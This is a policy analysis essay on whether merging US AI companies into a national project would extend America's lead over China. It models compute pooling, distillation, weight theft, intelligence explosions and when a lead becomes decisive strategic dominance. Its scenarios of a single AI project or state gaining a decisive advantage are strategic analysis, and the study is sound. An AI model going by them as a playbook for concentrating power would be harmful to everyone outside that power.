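If a merger multiplies compute by 4.5 and training compute grows fivefold each year, the merger gains about 11 months (ln 4.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.93 years), after which a company would reach the same scale without merging. If compute grew only fourfold each year, the gain would be 13 months. Berg and Ho's full project would bring training runs forward by about two years, partly by using more of its chips for a single run and building power supplies faster.

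However, the 11-month gain is only in the size of training runs. Models also improve because researchers find better algorithms, which let a developer train a better model this year than last year on the same chips. Extra compute therefore replaces less than a full year of progress in capability.

IFP's estimate accounts for this because it relates compute directly to capability. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 4.5-fold increase adds 13 × ln 4.5 ÷ ln 16, or about seven months. That is probably a better estimate of how much a merger would add to the American lead, though it assumes that the historical relationship holds for much larger training runs.

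The increase might also be smaller than 4.5-fold by now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If the United States has three-quarters, Google's compute equals a third of the American total, and pooling would only triple what Google has. Under IFP's conversion, that would add about five months to the lead. But Google owns some chips outside the United States and uses many for search, video and cloud customers, so its AI researchers have much less than a third.

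### How much could government money add?

Private companies are now spending much more than Berg and Ho's imagined project would. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly three times the project's Apollo-sized budget. The figures are not directly comparable, since capital spending includes offices, warehouses, ordinary data centres and projects abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the biggest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or about 2% of national income. Even that share is more than twice Apollo's.

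A government that wanted to double American investment would therefore have to find around $700 billion a year. Even if that money doubled the project's compute, it would add only about three months to the lead by IFP's conversion. The gain might be smaller, because Nvidia and its suppliers can produce only so many chips, and some of the money would push up prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out this price effect. Most of the computing power that nationalization could still add would come from merging the companies.

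The merged project could not use all that compute immediately. The companies' chips are in different places and run different software, some written for Google's processors and some for Nvidia's. Many of the chips also serve paying customers, so the project would have to cut off those customers or leave the chips out of its largest training runs. If it stopped selling AI services, it would lose revenue that helps pay for new chips.

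Before a large training run, engineers also have to run smaller experiments to find out what might go wrong, and they cannot run all of these at the same time. Berg and Ho suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than expected. A project with ten times as many chips would therefore not finish these experiments ten times faster.

Pooling research secrets could add to the gain from chips. One company may be better at collecting training data while another is better at reinforcement learning, and a merged project could combine their methods. It could also keep teams from repeating each other's experiments. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time this would save. Because American companies are usually only a few months apart, the leader would probably learn less from the others than they would learn from it.

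### What if China pools its compute too?

Several Chinese companies also train their own models, so a Chinese national project could combine their chips just as an American one could.

Suppose American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the largest project in each country controls the same share of its country's total. Merging a country's projects would then multiply its largest project's compute by 4.5. The table uses IFP's conversion to show the lead that chips alone would give the United States, before Chinese companies make up any time by copying.

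| Who merges their AI companies? | Largest American project's compute compared with largest Chinese project's | American lead from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| The United States only | 72 to 1 | 20 months |
| China only | 3.6 to 1 | 6 months |
| Both countries | 16 to 1 | 13 months |

If both countries merged their companies, each project would be 4.5 times as large as the biggest company it replaced, so the size ratio between the two countries' largest developers would stay the same. Both projects would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner than either country's companies would have separately.

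The more fragmented China's compute is, the more China would gain by matching an American merger. If its largest company had an eighth of the national total, a merger would multiply that company's compute by eight, and the United States would come out of the two mergers about three months worse off. If the largest Chinese company had half the total, the United States would come out about four months better off. The Chinese government could cancel the American gain without having as many chips, though how it would respond in practice is a separate question.

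Even a fully merged Chinese project would have much less compute than its American competitors. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that individual American technology giants have a larger number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. China could therefore halve the lead by merging its companies while the American ones stayed separate, but to take the lead it would need to obtain many more chips or use them much better.

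ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and when Chinese researchers find ways to use chips more efficiently, American companies can adopt them. DeepSeek has made several such discoveries and publishes its work openly, so a secretive Chinese national project might reveal less to the United States than DeepSeek does.

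### Bureaucracy and departures

Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative than several companies, but it does not estimate how much delay this would cause. Lawsuits, security clearances and a move to a guarded site might interrupt research for several months, but slower decisions and fewer competing ideas would hold back the project every year.

A six-month interruption would use up most of the seven months gained by merging the companies' compute. The government might avoid this by letting each company keep training on its existing chips while officials arranged the merger. But then it would have to wait longer for the benefits of pooling.

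A permanent slowdown would be worse. If the project progressed 20% more slowly than the companies would have, it would lose 2.4 months each year and use up a seven-month gain in about three years. If it were only half as fast, the gain would last 14 months. These percentages are only illustrations, but a merger shortly before very powerful AI arrives could work out better than one several years earlier, because the project would gain from the merged compute only once but would keep losing time to poor management.

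A government could also remove some delays. In the United States, a data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They find that delay harms a data centre's finances more than higher electricity prices, tariffs or taxes do. A national project might get permits faster and use the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue. How well officials ran the project would determine whether it saved more time on construction than it lost on research.

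Some researchers would leave, perhaps because they object to military control, dislike working in secrecy, or would lose the shares that make private laboratories attractive. Security rules could force out others. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Refusing to employ them would reduce one espionage risk, but the project would lose many of the most experienced researchers.

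Some of those people could go to work for Chinese companies, which would shrink the American lead both by slowing the American project and by helping its rivals. Chinese companies already have a large pool of talent to hire from. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, 80,000 Hours reports, and an increasing number stay there to work. The United States could try to keep foreign researchers by vetting them individually, but that would take time and would not eliminate the risk of espionage.

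### How a lead leaks away

A rival can narrow a lead by stealing the leading model, stealing the methods used to build it, or training its own model on the leading model's answers. These require different defences, and merging the companies would strengthen some more than others.

Even if China stole the weights of the best American model, it would need chips to run many copies, and it might not know how to train a better one. The United States would continue to develop new models, so a single theft would close the gap only briefly, though repeated thefts could keep it closed.

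Stolen methods take longer to use than a stolen model but may be more valuable, because a thief who learns how a laboratory prepares its data or organises its training can apply that knowledge to several generations of models. Guards and secure computers protect methods less well, since researchers carry many of them in their heads. Some methods spread without any crime, through published papers, conversations and changes of job.

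A Chinese company can send an American model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. This saves compute because the American company has already done the training that produced the skills being copied. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to the Hindustan Times, and their competitors can copy some of the results with much less compute.

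DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Matching a frontier model requires far more examples, but Chinese companies seem to be collecting them. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

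Distillation is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Anthropic's Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. The newsletter also mentions another possible reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

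tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The homegrown part depends on China's own chips, data and researchers. The other includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. A government that could reduce the American contribution would increase its lead without training a better model.

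Anthropic and OpenAI have already started hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are collecting answers for distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the amount of data such customers obtain by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the measures. They might succeed because, according to ChinaTalk, resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and many of the steps Claude takes.

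A national project could stop most distillation of its newest models by refusing to sell access to them. Separate companies could do the same, but each would give up revenue and might lose customers to a competitor that kept selling. The government could order all of them to withhold their best models, but it would need to replace the lost income or accept slower investment. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's less drastic defences might already cost it 5–7% of its revenue.

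### Would one project be harder to rob?

Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, argue that the United States will have no real lead until it secures its laboratories. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher said colleagues joked that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Insiders also told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights.

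Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews that readers cannot check. The measured half-year gap between Chinese and American models also suggests that Chinese companies cannot regularly obtain and use the newest American weights. Perhaps spies obtain older models, or steal methods that Chinese companies lack the chips to use. The Chinese government might also keep a stolen model secret, in which case tests of public models would not detect it.

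A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and Forethought expects it to receive more money and better help from government agencies. The difference in risk could be large. If each of five laboratories had a 20% chance of losing its model weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, there would be a 67% chance of at least one theft. The five laboratories are usually only a few months apart, so a theft from any of them would yield a model close to the frontier. A merged project could have a 60% chance of losing its weights, three times that of each separate laboratory, and the overall risk of theft would still be slightly lower.

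But a successful theft from the merged project could do far more damage, because the thief might get the best methods of all five companies at once. China would therefore have reason to attack the project harder and earlier, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought adds that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. It concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and it does not know which effect would be larger.

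Nationalizing the laboratories would not end American data centres' reliance on important components made in China. Harris and Harris warn that these components could provide ways to spy on or sabotage a national project. Replacing the suppliers would take years, so the government would have to choose between accepting that risk and a delay that might be longer than the time it gained from pooling.

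Companies can also improve their security without merging. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. According to Mathur, Anthropic has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the systems it uses internally. These fixes show that a private laboratory can make large improvements, but also that one of the most security-conscious companies had many weaknesses. The government could require all the laboratories to take similar steps and help pay for them.

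### Possible totals

The lead of a pooled American project would depend heavily on what China does and how much leaks. By IFP's figures, the United States is now 6.5 months ahead, because its compute advantage is worth 13 months and China recovers 6.5 of those by distillation. If only the United States merged its companies, its compute advantage would be worth 20 months. The lead would then be 13.5 months if China still recovered 6.5 months, but ten months, only 3.5 more than today, if China still recovered half of the advantage.

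A merger that interrupted American research for six months would reduce the 13.5-month lead to 7.5 months. If China also merged its companies, but without an interruption, the lead would fall to about two weeks. At the other extreme, a project that lost no time, prevented all distillation and faced a divided Chinese industry could get 20 months ahead. That would require nearly everything to go well, including things the American government does not control.

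The same figures suggest that stopping distillation would help the United States about as much as merging its companies. If the companies stayed separate but Chinese developers could no longer learn from their models, the lead would grow from 6.5 months to 13. A merged project that still leaked at today's rate would be 13.5 months ahead. The separate companies would have to give up some sales, but they could avoid the disruption of a merger, and Beijing would have no new American national project to match.

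## How fast must AI progress be for a lead of months to become dominance?

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI improves in those six months. If progress is slow, the lead matters little because the follower's systems will be almost as good as the leader's. If progress is very fast, the leader could have superintelligence while the follower's AI is only about as capable as a person.

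Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, one project would almost certainly finish before another had begun, and it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects could go through it together and keep each other in check. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. He also found that in past technology races the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead of its nearest competitor, so the American lead over China is fairly ordinary.

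The uncertain middle case matters most for nationalization. A simple model can show what the answer depends on, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its most important quantity.

### From months to capability

Suppose a single number can express each state's AI capability. Both states improve along the same path, and the follower is always *L* months behind. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is:

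*ratio = 2^(L/d)*

The exponent, *L/d*, is the lead measured in doublings. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead is half a doubling, and the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The same lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does, so waiting does not improve the leader's position.

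Progress might instead accelerate, as it would in an intelligence explosion. In a simple formula for this, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting a year before *T*, the next three doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. Real AI cannot become infinitely capable, so the formula must fail before *T*.

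The follower reaches each stage *L* months later, which gives:

*ratio = (T − t + L) ÷ (T − t)*

A year before *T*, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5. A month before *T*, it gives 7 ÷ 1, or 7. The ratio reaches 16 only 12 days before *T*. The two states would look evenly matched for most of the explosion, and their governments might have only weeks to notice the change.

Eventually growth must slow, perhaps because the easy improvements run out or because there are too few chips to test new ideas. Suppose capability doubles every month until it hits a ceiling and stops. A leader with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the ceiling. But the follower keeps doubling, so the ratio halves every month, and after six months the two are equal. If the leader needs a ratio of at least *R* to dominate, its advantage lasts this long after it stops improving:

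*months remaining = L − d × log₂(R)*

With *R* = 16, the leader has two months. Even if progress were almost instantaneous, the leader would never have more than the six months it started with. It would have to use its advantage in that time or find a way to stop the follower from catching up.

### When would a merger decide the outcome?

The same model gives the lead that a state needs for dominance while growth is steady:

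*required lead = d × log₂(R)*

If *R* is 16, the leader must be four doublings ahead, so the required lead is 4*d*. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. For simplicity, assume that nationalization removes the domestic competitors but does not change the lead over China.

If capability doubles in less than half a month, the lead needed for dominance is under two months, so the leading company could dominate everyone even without a merger. If doubling takes between half a month and a month and a half, the company is too close to its American competitors to dominate them. A merged project would have no American competitors and would be far enough ahead of China to dominate it, so in this range nationalization would determine whether there was one dominant state or two rival ones. If doubling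 takes longer than a month and a half, even the merged project would be too close to its Chinese rival to dominate it.

The result changes considerably if a fourfold advantage is enough, because the required lead is then only 2*d*.

| Ratio needed for dominance | One company could dominate without a merger | A merger decides the outcome | Two states remain even after a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *d* below 1 month | *d* from 1 to 3 months | *d* above 3 months |
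| 16 | *d* below 0.5 months | *d* from 0.5 to 1.5 months | *d* above 1.5 months |

If capability doubled every two months, a merged American project would dominate China with an *R* of 4 but not with an *R* of 16. Changing *R* shifts the middle range of doubling times, but the longest is always three times the shortest, because the lead over China is three times the lead at home.

A real merger would probably also change the lead over China. If pooling compute extended the lead to 13.5 months while China's companies stayed separate, the merged project could dominate at doubling times of up to 3.4 months with *R* = 16, or almost seven months with *R* = 4.

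The middle range also depends on the questionable assumption that the American government must merge AI companies to use their lead over China. If the leading company is six months ahead of China, the government might be able to use that lead by buying the company's services, or by requiring every American laboratory to give the armed forces its best model. Competition between American companies would not protect China from either policy. Nationalization matters most in this model if private companies can refuse the government's requests, or if the government could not use their AI quickly enough while they remained separate.

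### Does a lead last when progress speeds up?

The model assumes that, as progress accelerates, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended a version of this assumption but later decided it was a mistake.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even if progress were gradual and spread among many projects, contrary to the common view. He borrowed the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one great power could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole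 world of 1910.

If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the original pace, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if progress were gradual.

Kokotajlo's analogy does not require an estimate of *R*. A proportionally shorter lead would provide the same military advantage that 30 years of industrial progress did. But the analogy works only if 30 years was enough for dominance, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian. Also, none of the countries in his imagined war of 1910 had nuclear weapons.

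He also overstates how large a six-month lead would be. In his main scenario, the leading AI companies receive huge investments or are nationalized, stop sharing their discoveries, and keep a six-month lead halfway through takeoff. He compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to match the 30-year lead his argument requires.

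Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 secret ideas that its competitor lacks. If the competitor discovers 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to catch up. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, it needs less than four months to discover the same 90.

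He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time gap becomes much smaller. Published research and leaked methods act like the wind because they help both projects at once.

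In the simple model, the ratio depends on how many doublings ahead the leader is. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lead in months becomes ten times shorter, the number of doublings stays the same, so the ratio does too. Faster progress helps the leader only if the lead in months shrinks by a smaller factor than the doubling time.

Much depends on how quickly the follower can copy. Suppose Chinese developers always need three months to reproduce an American advance. That delay makes the leader 1.7 times as capable if AI capability doubles every four months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. But if the Chinese developers also use AI to copy, they may need only a fraction of the three months, and the ratio could stay close to 1.7 even at the faster pace.

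Kokotajlo originally thought leaks and espionage would speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he expected one AI project to leak less than a whole economy. A reader of his review argued that this could still make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was not sure it would offset the shrinking lead.

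Kokotajlo also considered whether the other countries could unite against the leader by sharing discoveries with one another and withholding them from the leading project. He thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. If the coalition succeeded, its members would have to decide who controlled the result.

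A national project could share less of its progress by withholding its models and papers, and it would still benefit from research published elsewhere. Kokotajlo suggests that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. A merged American project might exceed that share more easily than any one company.

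Kokotajlo had used Christiano's prediction to argue for one project's dominance, but Christiano doubted that a company could gain such an advantage. Kokotajlo does quote him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. A state already has an army and an economy that can use better AI, whereas a company would have to acquire them or gain influence over a government.

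### Can AI research speed itself up?

Doubling times of a month or two would probably require an intelligence explosion. In a software-led explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, which make AI more capable on the same chips and so better at finding further improvements. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (*Three types of intelligence explosion*, 2025) expect this kind of explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also required new chips and factories would spread power more widely.

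Whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on two opposing effects. More capable AI makes research faster, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this balance with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if:

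*a + (b × c) > 1*

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, existing knowledge alone has not been enough to keep growth steady, so firms have had to keep adding researchers. AI is unusual because better algorithms can also produce better researchers. *b × c* measures this effect.

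If the total is below 1, growth slows unless companies add researchers or chips. If it equals 1, growth is steady, as in the first version of the lead model. If it is above 1, growth accelerates. The formula with the date *T* corresponds to a total of 2, so it describes a much stronger feedback loop than acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI has reached that minimum. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. By their estimates, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

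Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold of 15% per point with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Surveyed Anthropic engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points accounted for the entire gain, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. If productivity had only doubled, the figure would be about 4%. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

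The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but they also cite a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% that the engineers' survey implies. But research effort might also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had increased 100-fold in six months. This evidence does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but we should be less confident that it hasn't than a comparison of 9% with 15% suggests.

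The benefit from each additional point is probably rising too. GPT-5 was far more useful for research than GPT-4, whereas the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely changed how researchers worked. So a feedback loop that was too weak over the past two years could become strong enough over the next two.

It could then weaken again if AI generates ideas much faster than researchers can test them, because testing requires chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other training outside the final runs for its products. Research could also slow down if choosing experiments still requires human judgement.

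A spurt of progress can stall if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one step 100 times more efficient but cannot improve the other. Total compute falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Even if the follower gained nothing from the improvement, it would have less than one additional doubling to make up.

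Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It could accelerate progress on those tasks while improving much more slowly at diplomacy, military planning or running a business. A country might then be far ahead on AI research benchmarks but only slightly ahead in the abilities that would let it coerce a rival.

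### How large might an explosion be?

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 how much progress a software explosion would produce if AI fully automated AI research. They guessed that it would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and that it was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years into the same period. Their estimates rely heavily on judgement because no company has yet fully automated its research.

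Suppose capability doubles every four months before the explosion and grows three times as fast during it, so that a year-long explosion would produce three years of ordinary progress. A leader with a six-month lead enters the explosion 2.8 times as capable as the follower. After five months it is 16 times as capable, and after six almost 23 times. The follower then enters its own explosion, and the ratio stops growing.

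The leader's explosion ends after a year, while the follower keeps improving at the faster rate for another six months. The ratio falls below 16 about a month after the leader slows down. In total, the leader has an advantage of at least 16 to 1 for eight months. If its explosion ended after only four months, the ratio would peak at about 11, so a leader that needed a ratio of 16 to dominate would never do so.

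In an earlier analysis, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerously steep. If the share of jobs AI could do rose steadily over the three years, a rival six months behind could automate about 87% of jobs when the leader reached 100%. Even that small gap could matter, because the last 13% might include the AI research that would let the leader accelerate.

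### Where is progress now?

No benchmark measures how much power AI gives a state, so none measures *d*. The nearest widely used substitute may be METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a skilled human would need for a task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Recent estimates suggest that this horizon doubles about every four months, although METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

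A time horizon twice as long does not necessarily make a state twice as powerful. The tasks mostly involve software, and the ability to finish a two-day task might be worth much more or much less than twice the ability to finish a one-day task. If we still use four months as a rough value for *d*, a six-month lead makes the leader 2.8 times as capable, which is not enough for dominance even when *R* is 4.

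The next table shows how much faster progress would have to become. It assumes the same leads as before, a two-month lead at home and a six-month lead over the foreign rival.

| Speed compared with today | Months to double | Ratio from a six-month lead | Outcome if *R* = 4 | Outcome if *R* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 2.8 | Two states | Two states |
| 2 times as fast | 2 | 8 | A merger decides | Two states |
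| 3 times as fast | 1.3 | 23 | A merger decides | A merger decides |
| 6 times as fast | 0.7 | 512 | One company could dominate | A merger decides |
| 10 times as fast | 0.4 | About 33,000 | One company could dominate | One company could dominate |

Davidson and Houlden's best guess is that a software explosion would bring AI progress to somewhere between three and ten times today's speed. On these assumptions, nationalization could decide whether a single actor dominates, or progress could be so fast that the leading company could dominate without a merger.

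Current progress seems to be much slower than that. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR more recently estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Both findings could be right if AI is speeding up progress more on easily checked tasks than on others. Even a twofold acceleration across all capabilities would leave two rival states if dominance required a 16-fold advantage.

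Outsiders cannot easily check this evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

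Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and said Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

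An increase from 1% to 26% does not mean that research is 26 times faster, or even 26% faster, because if people still have to approve every experiment, they may hold up work that Claude has finished. But an increase from 90% automation to 100% could speed up research much more than the first 26% did, because it would remove the last tasks that had to wait for a person.

Forecasters disagree about how soon that might happen. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, since an AI system might be able to build a successor without tripling the pace of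 progress.

Another way to estimate *d* is from the growth of effective compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a common estimate is that better algorithms add another threefold improvement each year. Together these imply a doubling time of a little over three months. The Institute for Progress's estimate that 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months gives almost the same result, because 16-fold growth is four doublings.

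By this measure, the current American lead of 6.5 months amounts to about two doublings, or a fourfold advantage, yet the United States does not dominate China. Perhaps dominance requires a much higher ratio of effective compute, or perhaps today's AI contributes too little to national power for any ratio to be decisive. In either case, faster progress would not be enough unless AI also became a much more important source of military and economic power.

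### Turning research into power

A state needs time to turn a more capable AI model into better weapons, because engineers have to design them, factories have to build them, and soldiers have to learn how to use them. If both states needed a year for this, the delay would not reduce the leader's advantage. A leader six months ahead in AI would still start using each advance six months before the follower.

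A lead of months gives a smaller advantage if usable power grows more slowly than AI research advances. If AI capability doubled every month in the laboratory but military power doubled only every six months, because factories couldn't keep up with new designs, a six-month lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable as its rival's but its armed forces only twice as powerful. Dominance would then depend on the six-month doubling time, and any calculation based on the speed of AI research would overstate the leader's advantage.

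Some uses of AI would face fewer of these delays. A state could apply better AI to hacking within days, since it would need little new equipment. It could also improve its planning or intelligence analysis using existing computers. A short lead is therefore more likely to lead to dominance if the leader can disable an opponent through software than if it has to build a larger army.

Two states with equally capable models could have very different amounts of AI labour, because one might have the compute to run many more copies. The ratio in the simple model covers only differences in AI quality, so it understates the advantage of a state with more chips. But thousands of extra copies might add little if they all have to wait for the same laboratory experiment or factory.

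It is also unknown how large a total advantage would be enough. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested an upper limit of half the world's economic output, on the grounds that an AI controlling more than that could probably win by brute force. Much smaller powers have conquered others in the past, so the necessary advantage might be far lower, but nuclear weapons are a reason to think it might be higher.

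Suppose the follower has 100 nuclear warheads that would survive a first strike, and the leader has a defence that stops each one 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one warhead gets through. A defence that was 99.9% reliable would reduce that chance to about 10%, which many governments would still find unacceptable. The leader might have 16 or even 64 times the follower's AI capability without being able to build such a defence.

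Dominance over a nuclear power depends more on whether the leader can overcome that state's nuclear deterrent than on the ratio of their capabilities. The leader might have to locate every submarine and mobile missile, disrupt the launch systems, or intercept nearly all the warheads. Superintelligence might make these possible, but the follower could respond by hiding its weapons better or building more. If the leader could not overcome the deterrent before the follower caught up, even a very fast takeoff would leave two states that could check each other.

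### Using the lead before it disappears

A government with a temporary advantage would also need to decide what to do with it. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen challenges supporters of an American AI race to explain what would happen after the United States reached AGI a year or two before China. He expects American success to prompt a much larger Chinese effort. American leaders could sabotage that effort, seek international approval for air strikes on it, share the technology in return for an agreement, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth.

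Only some of these choices could make the United States dominant, and Branwen doubts that its leaders would make them. If they merely enjoyed the growth, China would develop its own AGI and the lead would disappear. He also rejects waiting and asking the AI for a plan, because it might recommend only actions that leaders had already ruled out. An eight-month lead might be worth much less if the government spent six months debating how to use it.

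The leader might also want to use part of its lead for safety work. Forethought points out that a larger American lead could reduce the pressure to race, since the project could slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable, and still stay ahead. But the follower keeps improving during a pause, so if capability doubles every month, a three-month pause reduces a 64-fold advantage to an eightfold one.

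If dominance required a 16-fold advantage, the project would lose it by pausing for more than two months. It could pause for longer if its government were content to stay ahead of China without dominating it. Forethought warns that centralization might make any pause politically harder, because a project created to beat China would have to justify letting China catch up.

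## Which country gains if growth depends on factories, chips and energy?

A slower takeoff would change which national assets matter most. If AI systems can keep improving their own software on existing chips, progress depends on compute and research secrets, and the United States is ahead in both. If those improvements run out and further progress requires new chips, power plants and robots, the country that builds fastest will gain ground. Chip factories take years to build, so new ones could decide a ten-year race but would be useless in a six-month one.

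### Software, chip technology and full industrial production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops, besides the software loop, that could drive an intelligence explosion. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips and machines for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and mines that supply them, and the new chips run more AI.

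A software explosion would favour the United States, which would need little from other countries while it lasted.

An intelligence explosion that also required better chip technology would favour a coalition of countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, while the advanced factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The US government could merge OpenAI with Anthropic but could not nationalize ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan, so its partners would have some say over how fast an American national project could grow.

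A full industrial explosion would favour countries with many factories and plenty of energy. China has more of both than any other country, and energy exporters such as the Gulf states would also become more important. But if a software explosion came first, the United States might enter the industrial phase with AI that could design much better robots than China's AI could.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

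Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading AI country could come to produce almost all of the world's output without conquering anyone. The size of its economy alone would then give it a decisive strategic advantage. The essay is openly speculative, and it leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent this.

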